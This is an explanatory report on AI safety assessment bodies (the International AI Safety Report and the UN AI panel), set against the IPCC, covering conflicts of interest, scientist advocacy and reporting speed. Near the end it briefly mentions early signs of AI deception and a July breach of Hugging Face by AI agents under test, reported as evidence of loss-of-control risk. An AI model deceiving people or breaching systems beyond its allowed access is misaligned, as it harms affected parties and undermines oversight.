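### The contract with Mila

The British dispute began with a procurement notice, *International Resource* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In April 2025 DSIT announced that it would pay £720,000 to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded in Quebec, to help produce the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. DSIT needed an outside organisation to hire and pay the technical writers, designers and proofreaders. It awarded the contract without competition and confirmed the award in May, for work from June 2025 to the end of March 2026.

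DSIT justified the direct award mainly by Bengio's role as chair. A minister had appointed him and given him authority to decide the report's final scope, choose the writers and senior advisers, and manage the drafting. DSIT considered it essential that the writers answer to him, and argued that only a contract with Mila, "Yoshua's organisation", would ensure this. It also cited Mila's expertise and its large concentration of researchers in deep learning, the method behind current AI systems.

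This makes sense as management, because a chair must be able to direct the writers to answer for the text. But the department's stated reason for avoiding competition was also the relationship that a check for conflicts would need to examine. DSIT did carry out such a check, which the notice records with a single "Yes". Kahl reports that when the question of publishing the assessment or a summary came up in the House of Lords, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that the assessment existed.

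Nothing in either notice suggests that Bengio gained personally, and most of the money was evidently for other people's work. The funding may still raise questions, since Pachauri had to defend his fees even though they too had gone to his institute. A one-page summary of the assessment would probably have caused DSIT less trouble than the questions in Parliament did.

### The Alignment Project's grant

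The British government also supports LawZero. The AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments and several philanthropies, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Bengio joined its advisory board in July 2025. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, is also a member.

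More than 800 teams applied in the first round. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals, sent the full versions to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60, including LawZero's work on Scientist AI. LawZero's grant therefore comes from a fund that OpenAI and Anthropic support, though their contributions may not have paid for it.

In October 2026 the government answered a Lords question about the arrangement. According to Kahl, it said the grant was up to £697,756 over 21 months, for staff costs and overheads, and that the advisory board had "no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not answer the part of the question about which interests board members had declared and whether anyone had stepped aside.

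The most important safeguard is keeping the board out of grant selection, and the institute seems to have done so. But the board is supposed to guide the direction of the research, so a member could still help his own organisation by arguing that its subject deserves priority. The institute published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so Bengio could have influenced that call only if officials had consulted him beforehand. They have not said whether they did.

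### When recusal is not enough

The three usual ways to deal with a scientist's outside ties are disclosure, which lets other people take the ties into account; recusal, which keeps the scientist out of decisions the ties affect; and exclusion, which keeps the scientist off the body altogether. In the summer of 2026 the British government tried recusal in a prominent case, but the arrangement ended in a resignation within days of becoming public.

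Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research and is another backer of the Alignment Project. On 31 July officials learned that he intended to take a post at Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could remain as chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not let the company use what he learned at ARIA, according to McDonald (2026), the science minister's letter to the Commons committee. His appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called it a clear conflict of interest. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September, writing that he did not want to distract from its work.

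He stayed on until early November under stricter terms. ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict was too large for recusal to manage. McDonald listed the safeguards in detail but did not say what conflict would be too large.

Clifford is an administrator and investor, not a scientific assessor, but his case shows that how well recusal works depends on how many decisions a person's tie affects. ARIA funds so much AI research that its chair would have had to recuse himself repeatedly. Critics of the UN panel and of Bengio have often conflated three different charges, and recusal does not address each equally well.

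### Profit from AI

The first charge is that scientists stand to gain when AI companies do well. It applies most clearly to panel members who work for such companies or own part of one. The UN already publishes members' employers but not their shares and options, which may be worth more to them than a salary. Disclosing these holdings would give governments new information.

Recusal suits findings about a particular company. Barral could leave the discussion when the panel assesses a Google model. The panel would still need a threshold, because AI companies have so many ties to one another. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, but it would be excessive to keep Tadesse, who works with governments and non-profits from a laboratory in Kenya, away from every finding about OpenAI. Recusal does little for broad conclusions, such as how fast AI is advancing or whether regulation is keeping up,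 since these affect every company.

Morse and colleagues proposed excluding people with direct ties to industry or government from the UN panel's central committee, which would have had 15 to 20 experts. This rule would deprive the panel of people who have seen how companies build and test their systems before release. It could also make the membership less diverse, because in some countries foreign technology companies are among the few places where AI researchers can do well-funded work.

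The panel could recover some of this knowledge without giving company employees a say in the conclusions. In a related submission, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested an advisory council of large and small AI firms, and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The panel may already consult outsiders informally. An engineer can explain a test to the panel without helping to decide what the test means, and this arrangement loses much less knowledge than a ban on contact would.

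### Money from people who fear catastrophe

The second charge is that scientists whose funders worry about catastrophic risk have the opposite bias, towards alarm. Tucker and colleagues observed that the preliminary report gave much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They asked the panel to explain how it had ranked its topics, but did not question anyone's integrity.

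*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, a harsher article in Tech Policy Press, attributes the emphasis to Bengio's outlook and argues that warnings of extinction serve as free advertising for the companies. This argument is hard to test because, by its logic, any warning about a powerful product, even an accurate one, would be advertising.

The order of events also suggests that donors support Bengio because they agree with him, and that their money did not shape his opinion. He signed both public warnings in 2023, two years before LawZero existed. Donors' money may still affect the field as a whole. If a few rich donors pay for many papers on loss of control, a panel that summarises existing research will find plenty on that subject and less on, say, the effects of AI on languages with few speakers.

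Disclosure is the most useful remedy, since it takes little effort and lets a delegation see which findings come from a closely connected group. Recusal is a poor fit, because a scientist's general outlook affects everything he writes. It is better to follow the InterAcademy Council's advice that a panel balance members who hold strong opinions with colleagues who think differently. But Bengio could reasonably step aside from any passage that compares Scientist AI with rival approaches, because LawZero has something definite to gain there.

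The panel would make a serious mistake if it excluded researchers because of their funding ties. Many researchers outside AI companies who study loss of control depend on the same few funders. Without these researchers, most of the remaining specialists would be company employees, whose ties are harder to defend.

### Several posts at once

The third charge, made by Kahl, is that Bengio has held several kinds of authority at once and that each institution checks only its own decision. The charge does not depend on anyone having been paid.

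| Bengio's post | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Chair, International AI Safety Report | Settles the scope and chooses the writers |
| Co-chair, UN AI panel | Leads the panel and helps to write its rules |
| Member, Alignment Project advisory board | Guides the direction of research, without choosing grants |
| Co-president, LawZero | Leads a project that the Alignment Project funds |
| Chair of the group advising the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Advises one of the Alignment Project's backers |
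| Member, EU scientific panel on AI | Advises on the EU's AI law |

All of these posts are public, but an account of how they affect one another is missing. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's board, leads one of its grantees and advises a Canadian institute that helps fund the project. Each link may be harmless, but the officials who approved one may not have looked at the others.

Recusal works best against this charge because the overlaps occur in particular decisions that someone can identify in advance. Bengio could stay out of any discussion of the Alignment Project's priorities that covers LawZero's field, and the AI Security Institute could publish his recusal. If he has already recused himself, the government had an easy answer to the charge and didn't give it to the Lords.

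Limiting the number of posts one scientist can hold would be a mild form of exclusion. It would lose prestige but little expertise, since Bengio could still give evidence to a body he did not lead. Governments ask for him partly because other governments have done so, and Britain cited his place on a UN advisory board when it appointed him. Kahl compares this to the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", in which recognition attracts more recognition.

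This concentration of leadership weakens AI scientists' standing even if every decision is honest. When the British-sponsored report and the UN panel reach the same conclusion about a risk, a delegation has less reason to take the second as confirmation of the first if the same man led both. In 2010, the IPCC's defenders could point to temperature records from separate groups in several countries. AI scientists will need assessments with different leaders before they can make a similar argument.

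## Advocacy by scientists who hold office

Yoshua Bengio leads two assessments that make no policy recommendations, and he has also signed public appeals for strict limits on AI. Rajendra Pachauri campaigned in his own name while he chaired the IPCC, which also cannot recommend policies in its reports. Neither man clearly broke the rule against recommending policies, because it covers what a panel publishes and leaves open much of what its chair may say elsewhere.

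### What the rule covers

Under the IPCC's principles (IPCC 1998), reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. The better-known wording, "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", appears in IPCC (2010), a statement issued about two weeks after the panel disowned its date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. Both texts concern the information the panel provides. In 2012, governments adopted a communications strategy that also covers people who represent the panel. They are asked to avoid statements that could be taken for advocacy.

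Authors mostly follow the rule by writing conditional sentences. The 2018 report on 1.5°C found that carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 in the modelled pathways that kept warming to about that level, but it did not tell governments to make that cut. A minister can accept the finding and still decide that the cut would cost too much. Campaigners often quoted the figure as an instruction, but a delegate who objected could point to the text.

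A common objection is that a panel makes a value judgement when it chooses what to assess. The 2001 report's "burning embers" chart, for example, used bands of colour, deepening to red, to show how the risks of climate change grow with temperature. Its authors wanted to judge the evidence themselves and let governments decide which risks were dangerous. An American government reviewer thought even this came too close to prescription, while other reviewers found the chart too conservative. When the authors updated the chapter for the next assessment, a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with 2°C as a limit. In 2014 Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing dotted lines from a new version of the chart so that it would look neutral.

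The choice of scenarios raises the same problem. Many scenarios in the IPCC's 2014 assessment met ambitious targets by assuming that countries would grow crops for energy, burn them and bury the carbon dioxide on an enormous scale, which nobody had come close to doing. The IPCC did not recommend the technology, but it has since appeared in national plans, and critics think the scenarios made it look indispensable. Modellers had given very little attention to futures without economic growth.

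The rule is still useful even though, as the objection says, a panel can't be completely neutral. Delegations can check whether a sentence tells them what to do, and strike it out if it does. They can argue separately about whether the report left out an option.

### Pielke's four roles

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke, the political scientist who criticised the IPCC's handling of conflicts of interest, described four ways for a scientist to deal with policy.

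| Role | What the scientist does | If asked about a carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and leaves its use to others | Points to the published research |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision-makers | Estimates how far a given tax would cut emissions |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one option | Urges the government to adopt the tax |
| Honest broker | Sets out a range of options and their consequences | Compares the tax with regulation, subsidies and doing nothing |

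Pielke accepts all four roles but objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, in which scientists promote a policy while claiming only to report the facts. In his view, an arbiter is enough when people share a goal and the evidence is fairly certain. When people disagree about values, facts alone can't settle the matter, and scientists have to choose between arguing for one option and widening the range of options. He thinks a committee with varied views makes a better honest broker than any individual.

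The climate negotiations involve disagreement about values. The IPCC acts as an arbiter when it estimates warming and comes closer to an honest broker when it compares ways to cut emissions. The objection about choosing what to assess applies most strongly to the broker, since someone has to decide which options to compare. Pielke's scheme is less helpful for chairs, because a chair leads a committee that acts as a broker but also has personal opinions that reporters will ask about.

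### Pachauri in his own name

At a press conference in Paris in January 2008, Pachauri, a vegetarian, asked people to eat less meat. He added that the IPCC had been afraid to say this before but had now said it. This was a poor choice of words, because the panel had assessed emissions from livestock without telling anyone what to eat. In September, he suggested that people start by giving up meat one day a week.

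Pachauri's support for a limit of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air mattered more to negotiators. James Hansen and colleagues had proposed the figure in 2008, when the concentration was already about 385 and rising. In August 2009 he told the news agency AFP that as chairman he could not take a position, but that "as a human being" he fully supported the goal. Small island states and many of the poorest countries wanted a target at about this level, while the European Union and the big emitters were working towards 2°C, which allowed a higher concentration. So four months before the Copenhagen conference, the IPCC's chair had sided with one group of delegations against another.

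Pachauri's distinction between the chairman and the human being was clear enough, but the interview was news only because he was the chairman.

Delegations showed no sign of punishing Pachauri for his advocacy. Governments re-elected him eight months after his remarks in Paris. The Saudi negotiator who attacked the IPCC in Copenhagen cited the East Anglia emails, not Pachauri's opinion on 350 ppm. But Pachauri did not persuade the big emitters, and the Copenhagen Accord referred to 2°C rather than 350 ppm.

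When the InterAcademy Council announced its 2010 review of the IPCC, it listed controversy over the panel's "perceived impartiality toward climate policy" among the reasons. Its report warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility. That may be true of its credibility with the public, but the council offered no test of the claim, and the votes of governments are evidence against it. Pachauri's campaigning probably did its harm less directly, in that readers already knew him as an advocate when newspapers published charges about his finances.

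Robert Watson, who had criticised President Bush's climate policy, lost the US government's support and then his position as IPCC chair. The Indian government did not turn against Rajendra Pachauri over his remarks on eating meat or on the target of 350 parts per million for atmospheric carbon dioxide. The difference suggests that advocacy most endangers a chair's position when it annoys a powerful government that can nominate somebody else at the next election.

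### Hansen's arrests

Hansen went much further. In June 2009, while he still ran his NASA institute, police arrested him at a protest against mountaintop coal mining in West Virginia. More arrests followed outside the White House, including two at protests against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, in 2011 and 2013. He retired from NASA in 2013, partly to support lawsuits against the government. In 2015 he called the Paris Agreement "a fraud".

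No IPCC chair could have done this and kept the confidence of a plenary. But Hansen never led the panel, so he did not need Saudi Arabia or the United States to regard him as impartial. His arrests don't seem to have damaged trust in his institute's data. In March 2010, nine months after his first arrest, a House of Commons committee defended the East Anglia temperature record and cited NASA's similar record, which Hansen's institute compiled. The committee could rely on the data without trusting Hansen's politics, because other groups had found much the same warming.

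When a scientist leads an assessment, delegates have to rely on that person to give each of them a fair hearing, because there is no second chair to compare with the first.

### Lee and Skea

Pachauri's successors have been more careful, though both have spoken out. Soon after his election in 2015, Hoesung Lee told reporters that he would choose a price on carbon as the most important part of climate work. This was an economist's opinion, but it also favoured one policy over others. For most of his term he kept to the reports' findings, which were themselves alarming. In 2022 he called one report a dire warning about the consequences of inaction.

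In interviews just after his election in July 2023, Jim Skea said that the world would not end if it warmed by more than 1.5°C, and that constant messages of doom could paralyse people. He was calmer than Pachauri had been, but his remark was not neutral to everyone. Some low-lying island states regard 1.5°C as the limit of their survival, and a delegate from one of them could fairly ask whether "the world" included their country.

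Skea's restraint has won him little from the governments that resist the panel. During his term, the United States stopped attending and then announced its withdrawal, and Saudi Arabia, India and others have delayed his timetable. Restraint removes one argument that a hostile delegation could use, but the delegation may have many others.

### Experiments with an invented scientist

Many researchers avoid advocacy because they fear losing credibility. Boykoff and Oonk (2018) surveyed and interviewed American climate researchers to learn why some welcome public engagement while others shun the "advocate" label. John Kotcher of George Mason University saw this fear during his four years at the US National Academy of Sciences. He told Eos, a science news magazine, that there was "a lot of normative pressure" against anything that resembled advocacy.

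In the summer of 2014 Kotcher and his colleagues tested whether the fear was justified, and they published the results in 2017. The experiment, as described by Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans. Each read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts by him. The posts

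- reported that carbon dioxide had recently passed 400 parts per million;
- described the risks and impacts of climate change;
- discussed the pros and cons of two policies;
- urged action without saying what kind;
- supported limits on emissions from power plants;
- supported building more nuclear power plants.

The readers then rated Wilson's credibility, said whether they thought science or politics motivated him, and reported how much they trusted climate scientists or weathercasters in general. Only the nuclear post lowered his credibility, and according to Eos the drop was slight. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, so readers may have objected more to the policy than to a scientist supporting one. Hansen took that risk in practice when he signed an open letter in favour of nuclear power in 2013.

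One of Kotcher's colleagues wrote in The Conversation that conservatives rated Wilson lower whether or not he advocated anything. Wilson made no openly partisan statement, and readers saw all six posts as more scientific than political.

The same group then compared topics in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), in which 2,453 American adults read a scientist's statement about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The statement gave only information or also made a proposal, either uncontroversial or controversial. The researchers later found mistakes in their cleaned data and published new figures in January 2019 in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019), but their overall conclusions did not change. In the corrected figures, the controversial proposal lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 for flu and raised it by 0.26 for severe weather.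 For climate change the difference was only 0.01. Readers judged the scientist largely by the motive they perceived, such as serving the public or trying to persuade it.

A more recent experiment, reported in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), used two of Pielke's roles. The researchers gave 996 Dutch adults an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a factual version by an invented professor, as a science arbiter might write it. The other half read a longer version in which the professor told people to get rid of their tiles, proposed financial help and mentioned that he had cleared his own garden. Each version came with either a bar chart or a stock photograph.

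Readers rated the professor on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and concern for society. The four groups' average scores ranged from 5.1 to 5.3 out of seven, and no two groups differed significantly. When the researchers ignored the pictures and compared only the two texts, the advocate scored slightly higher. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 200 experiments. The gap was widest for sensitivity, while scores for competence and trustworthiness hardly differed between the texts.

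The advocate's version did not make readers feel more inclined to green their gardens. It also divided them a little, as people with little concern about climate change rated the advocate lower than the neutral professor, while people with a lot of concern rated the advocate higher. Garden tiles are among the mildest subjects in climate policy, so the split might well be wider over coal or meat.

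### What people say they want from scientists

*Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 884 members of the public in Germany and the United States and 1,107 climate researchers about scientists' role in politics. According to van Sebille and colleagues, 74% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans surveyed thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Most did not want scientists to endorse climate protests, which counts against Hansen's approach. Open support for a policy did not affect how trustworthy or honest people thought a scientist was, but it did make the scientist seem less objective.

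Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should advocate specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter took no side. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from one to five, and no country's average was low. However, the questions were about scientists in general, and the survey did not test how people react when a particular scientist takes a position they dislike.

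YouGov reports that 66% of the IPCC authors and editors who answered a 2021 survey by *Nature* said they engaged in climate advocacy. Delegations have negotiated for years with a panel in which personal advocacy is common.

### Readers and delegates

None of this research measures an officeholder's standing with governments. The experiments used invented scientists and ordinary readers, who saw one post or article and had no stake in the outcome. A delegate in an IPCC plenary deals with a real chair for years, has instructions from a government, and may represent a country that would pay for the policy the chair supports. No experiment has tested how hostile delegations respond to a sitting chair's advocacy, and such an experiment seems impractical.

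Some of the findings are still suggestive. In Germany and the United States, the scientist was seen as less objective but suffered little harm to their general reputation. A delegation, however, needs objectivity in a chair more than any other quality. Van Sebille and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a persuasive tone lowered trust when it clashed with what people expected of the speaker. Trust did not fall when the scientist was open about wanting to persuade. A panel that promises neutrality leads people to expect that its chair won't try to persuade them, so the chair probably has less freedom than Dr Wilson had.

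Average levels of trust can also mislead in diplomacy. The 2025 survey's researchers warn that a small distrustful minority matters if it includes people in power. In a body that works by consensus, even if nine members in ten believe a scientist, the tenth can still hold up the budget.

### Bengio as chair and as researcher

Much like Pachauri, Bengio separates some of his remarks from his role as chair. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the second International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, he said as a researcher that it was in countries' "rational interest" to reach an international agreement on AI, as they had on nuclear risks. The interview does not label his comment that slow progress in managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers" as a researcher's view.

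He sounded more cautious in his official statement on the first full report. In Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, he said he hoped the report would help "constructive and evidence-based discussion" and give policymakers a common basis.

Outside the reports, he has supported much stronger measures than he could recommend in them. In October 2025 he signed another public statement from the Future of Life Institute. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A month earlier, he and Maria Ressa backed an appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, also list them both on a declaration that governments must act now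 to manage AI for the public good.

Governments knew or could have known all this when they approved the UN AI panel's members in February 2026. Even the American delegate, who voted against the list, did not object to either of them by name. As with Pachauri's re-election, known advocacy did not stop delegations from accepting a scientist. But nobody had yet seen how the two would behave in office.

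### The press conference of 1 July 2026

The panel released its preliminary report in New York on 1 July. Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first. United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) gives his advice to governments as "Do not wait". He then left the co-chairs to present the findings, out of respect, he said, for the panel's independence. The UN had divided the roles so that a politician, rather than the scientists, drew the policy lesson. A suspicious delegate might still have noticed that Guterres had picked the 40 candidates for the panel and was now using its report to support his own call for shared rules.

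As co-chair, Bengio warned in the press release (United Nations, 2026) that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. He told reporters that AI was already writing most of the code for its successors, which could lead to a rapid cycle in which each system builds a better one. Some people at AI companies expected this within 18 months to two years. Bengio called himself agnostic about the date, but said it was his role "to raise a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready".

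This barely counts as an arbiter's statement in Pielke's scheme. It describes a possible future and a lack of preparation without specifying a remedy, but "not ready" implies that somebody should get ready.

Reporters repeatedly asked the panel for recommendations. Al Jazeera's correspondent asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and spoil its ability to provide evidence. Ressa described the report as "policy relevant but not policy prescriptive by design", and said this made it usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

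The rule would have allowed the panel to examine the idea. The IPCC is allowed to assess what a carbon tax would do, and an AI panel could likewise compare an international testing body with national ones or with the companies' own tests. Lack of time is a better excuse for the omission than neutrality, since the 40 members wrote their report in about six weeks.

AFP's correspondent made the strongest challenge, saying that thirty years ago the IPCC had also confined itself to explaining the science, and that because this had not worked, many of its experts had since joined the campaign for action. Bengio replied that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues were active in policy debates outside the UN, but that inside the panel they kept evidence apart from people's preferences because mixing the two distorts the truth. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example,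 and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep the two separate.

Governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries, but the co-chairs' own opinions also mix politics with science. Removing government approval would not change that, which makes this an awkward example.

The speakers also blurred the separation several times during the event. When a reporter asked what the panel would do if governments ignored it, Ressa began to answer, then said she was speaking "not as a panel chair" and argued that citizens would have to press their governments. A Reuters correspondent concluded that poorer countries could not deal with the concentration of AI power on their own and would need a broader initiative, and Bengio answered, "I didn't say it, but yeah." Ressa also said the report's firmest conclusion was that governance most urgently needs to move from policing individual posts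 to regulating the systems that spread them, a statement that an IPCC Working Group III author would have had trouble getting past a plenary.

The co-chairs published a joint message on the day of the launch. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists it separately from the report, and the press release calls it personal. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026) quotes its claim that competition is leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". The message also warned that AI was becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". The other 38 members did not sign it, but it appeared on the panel's own website. Pachauri gave his opinion on 350 ppm in an interview two years after the report it drew on, so readers could more easily distinguish his opinion from the report.

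### Accusations of alarmism

Bengio's critics accused him of alarmism well before he held office at the UN. Days before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Meta had a large stake in openly released models, but LeCun had held his views on AI risk for years.

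A government made a similar complaint in 2025. The first full safety report came out about two weeks before the Paris summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Vance spoke for a delegation, so his remark is much closer to a loss of standing than anything LeCun wrote. But it would be wrong to blame Bengio's signatures, because the same administration also withdrew from the IPCC, even though its chair had been warning people against doom.

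Ressa answered the charge by saying that 40 people from different backgrounds do not drift towards the most frightening claim. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The IPCC's history supports her. For example, it left some sea level estimates out of its 2007 headline figures. Ressa's panel was also restrained where its evidence was thin. Mila notes that it drew no firm conclusions about AI's environmental footprint or its effects on the wider economy.

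Bengio told reporters that AI might plateau or continue to improve exponentially, and that governments needed policies that would work in either case. He and Ressa both described an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who wait for conclusive proof may find that it is too late to act. In February, Bengio had told Transformer that there was now evidence for several dangers that had been purely theoretical a year earlier, including early signs of deception. The Hugging Face breach in July made his claim harder to dismiss.

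These replies are a good defense of the report, but not of the joint message. Calling a risk "grossly underestimated" requires knowing its true size, and Bengio had just told reporters that nobody knew it. A delegation that wanted to dismiss the panel as alarmist would find more support in the message than in the findings.

### The complaint about neutral wording

Other critics think the panel was too cautious in what it said about the companies. Eryk Salvaggio argues in Tech Policy Press that the panel, in trying to sound neutral, described AI as if nobody had made it. He compares its definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some degree of autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act restored the reference to design, but the panel mentioned neither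 design nor objectives and described AI systems as ones that "perceive, learn and act".

Salvaggio believes that this wording steers policy towards what the systems do and away from the people who decided to build them that way. He sees Bengio's outlook in it, since Bengio often warns about systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect. He also quotes the report's own statement that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm, and thinks much of the rest of the report undermines it.

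The comparison of definitions is persuasive, but the consequences may be smaller than he fears. A law can define AI without mentioning developers and still make them responsible. The EU's AI Act does this by defining the "provider" of a system separately and giving them most of the duties. Governments that borrow the panel's definition could do the same.

Comparing the report with the joint message strengthens his criticism. In the message, Bengio and Ressa wrote that "a handful of companies and a handful of governments" are making the most consequential decisions about humanity's future. The report documents how concentrated AI has become, including the United States' share of about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. But the plainest statement of who is responsible appears only in the joint message, which no delegation has to treat as the panel's finding. The panel could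 include that statement in its next annual report, due before the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, if the other 38 members agree that the evidence supports it.

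## Speed: assessing a field that changes within months

The UN AI panel's first full annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after its preliminary one. Some of the preliminary report's evidence was out of date by the end of 2026. IPCC authors work far more slowly, which is usually not a problem because their main findings change little from one report to the next.

### Three timetables

An IPCC assessment cycle lasts five to seven years, according to *Back to basics for the IPCC* by Slade, Pathak and colleagues, who had worked in the units that supported the sixth assessment. That assessment was the longest and busiest so far. Governments elected its leaders in October 2015 and approved its final synthesis in March 2023.

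Part of that time goes on starting again, because the working groups dissolve at the end of each cycle and the new co-chairs have to set up support units with few of the old staff. Outlines, author selection and rounds of review follow. Pressing the authors to hurry would probably fail, because they are volunteers and the literature keeps growing. In September 2022 the co-chairs at the time warned that "a significant number of authors" would not take part again or would not recommend it to others.

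Yoshua Bengio's team publishes the International AI Safety Report about once a year. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read early drafts, and then government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined draft. The team issued two short updates in October and November 2025, then published the full report in February 2026, using evidence up to December 2025. To keep the work manageable, they limited the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the previous edition had covered.

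The UN AI panel had the least time. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days later.

| | IPCC physical science report | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | October 2015 | February 2025 | March 2026 |
| Evidence up to | January 2021 | December 2025 | Spring 2026, for test scores |
| Published | August 2021 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
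| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None | None |

### From cut-off to publication

Working Group I accepted literature for its latest report until 31 January 2021 and published on 9 August, a gap of just over six months. The gap for the 2026 AI report was about two months, so its evidence was more recent at publication.

The AI report loses this advantage when we compare how much each subject changed before its report appeared. The planet has been warming by about 0.2°C per decade, or 0.01°C in six months, which is far less than the ordinary variation from year to year. For AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown by 22 to 41% in the two months before the AI report appeared, and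 by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 over a six-month gap like the IPCC's.

Some developments in those two months were not continuations of any measured trend. In late January 2026, an entrepreneur opened Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents post messages to one another. It opened too late to be included in the February report. In July, the UN panel pointed out that tests of single agents cannot detect the risk of harm from interactions between agents.

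How long a report stays in use after publication matters more than the delay before publication. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In July the UN panel put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion, though the two groups may not have counted in the same way. By the end of the year, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The half-hour figure was careful when it was published, but a delegate who quoted it in December would have misled listeners.

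Governments will have to rely on the IPCC's evidence from January 2021 until at least spring 2028, and possibly longer if they stay deadlocked over the timetable. The IPCC's central findings will almost certainly still hold.

### How the panel wrote a report in 120 days

Bengio told the General Assembly in June how the panel worked, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). Members sorted themselves into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the content. Any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. After the panel met in person in Madrid in April, a smaller editorial group made the urgent decisions about the text. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

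In Madrid they also discussed what to do if one member's strong disagreement with a conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would approve or reject the final text, and that the report would record any rejection at the end. Nobody rejected it. This rule probably saved more time than any other, because it gave none of the 40 members the veto that every government has in an IPCC plenary.

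The panel also lacked some checks. Bengio described no round of comments from outside reviewers, and said only that the panel might later set up a way to consult other experts. Britain's delegate asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. These questions were fair, since outside reviewers had raised doubts about the IPCC's glacier claim before publication.

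Delegations were short of time as well. IISD reported that South Korea had asked to see the report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its findings. The Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after publication. The panel's website has the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. To prepare for the meeting, a ministry that works in Arabic or Spanish therefore had to rely on the summary, a ten-minute read, or translate the full report.

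### The first thematic brief

The General Assembly's resolution allows the panel to write short thematic briefs between its annual reports. The European Union's delegate told the co-chairs in June that AI was developing faster than annual reporting cycles, asked about rapid assessments, and suggested nine topics for briefs. Ressa mentioned several topics that members had discussed, including the environment, child safety and financial markets.

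The panel chose none of these for its first brief, which assessed July's breach of Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The brief came out on 21 September, about two months after the breach, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The IPCC has nothing as quick. Its special reports are the nearest equivalent, and the one on 1.5°C took nearly three years from the request in Paris to approval in South Korea.

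The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief as an "advance unedited version". Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), mentions no outside reviewers.

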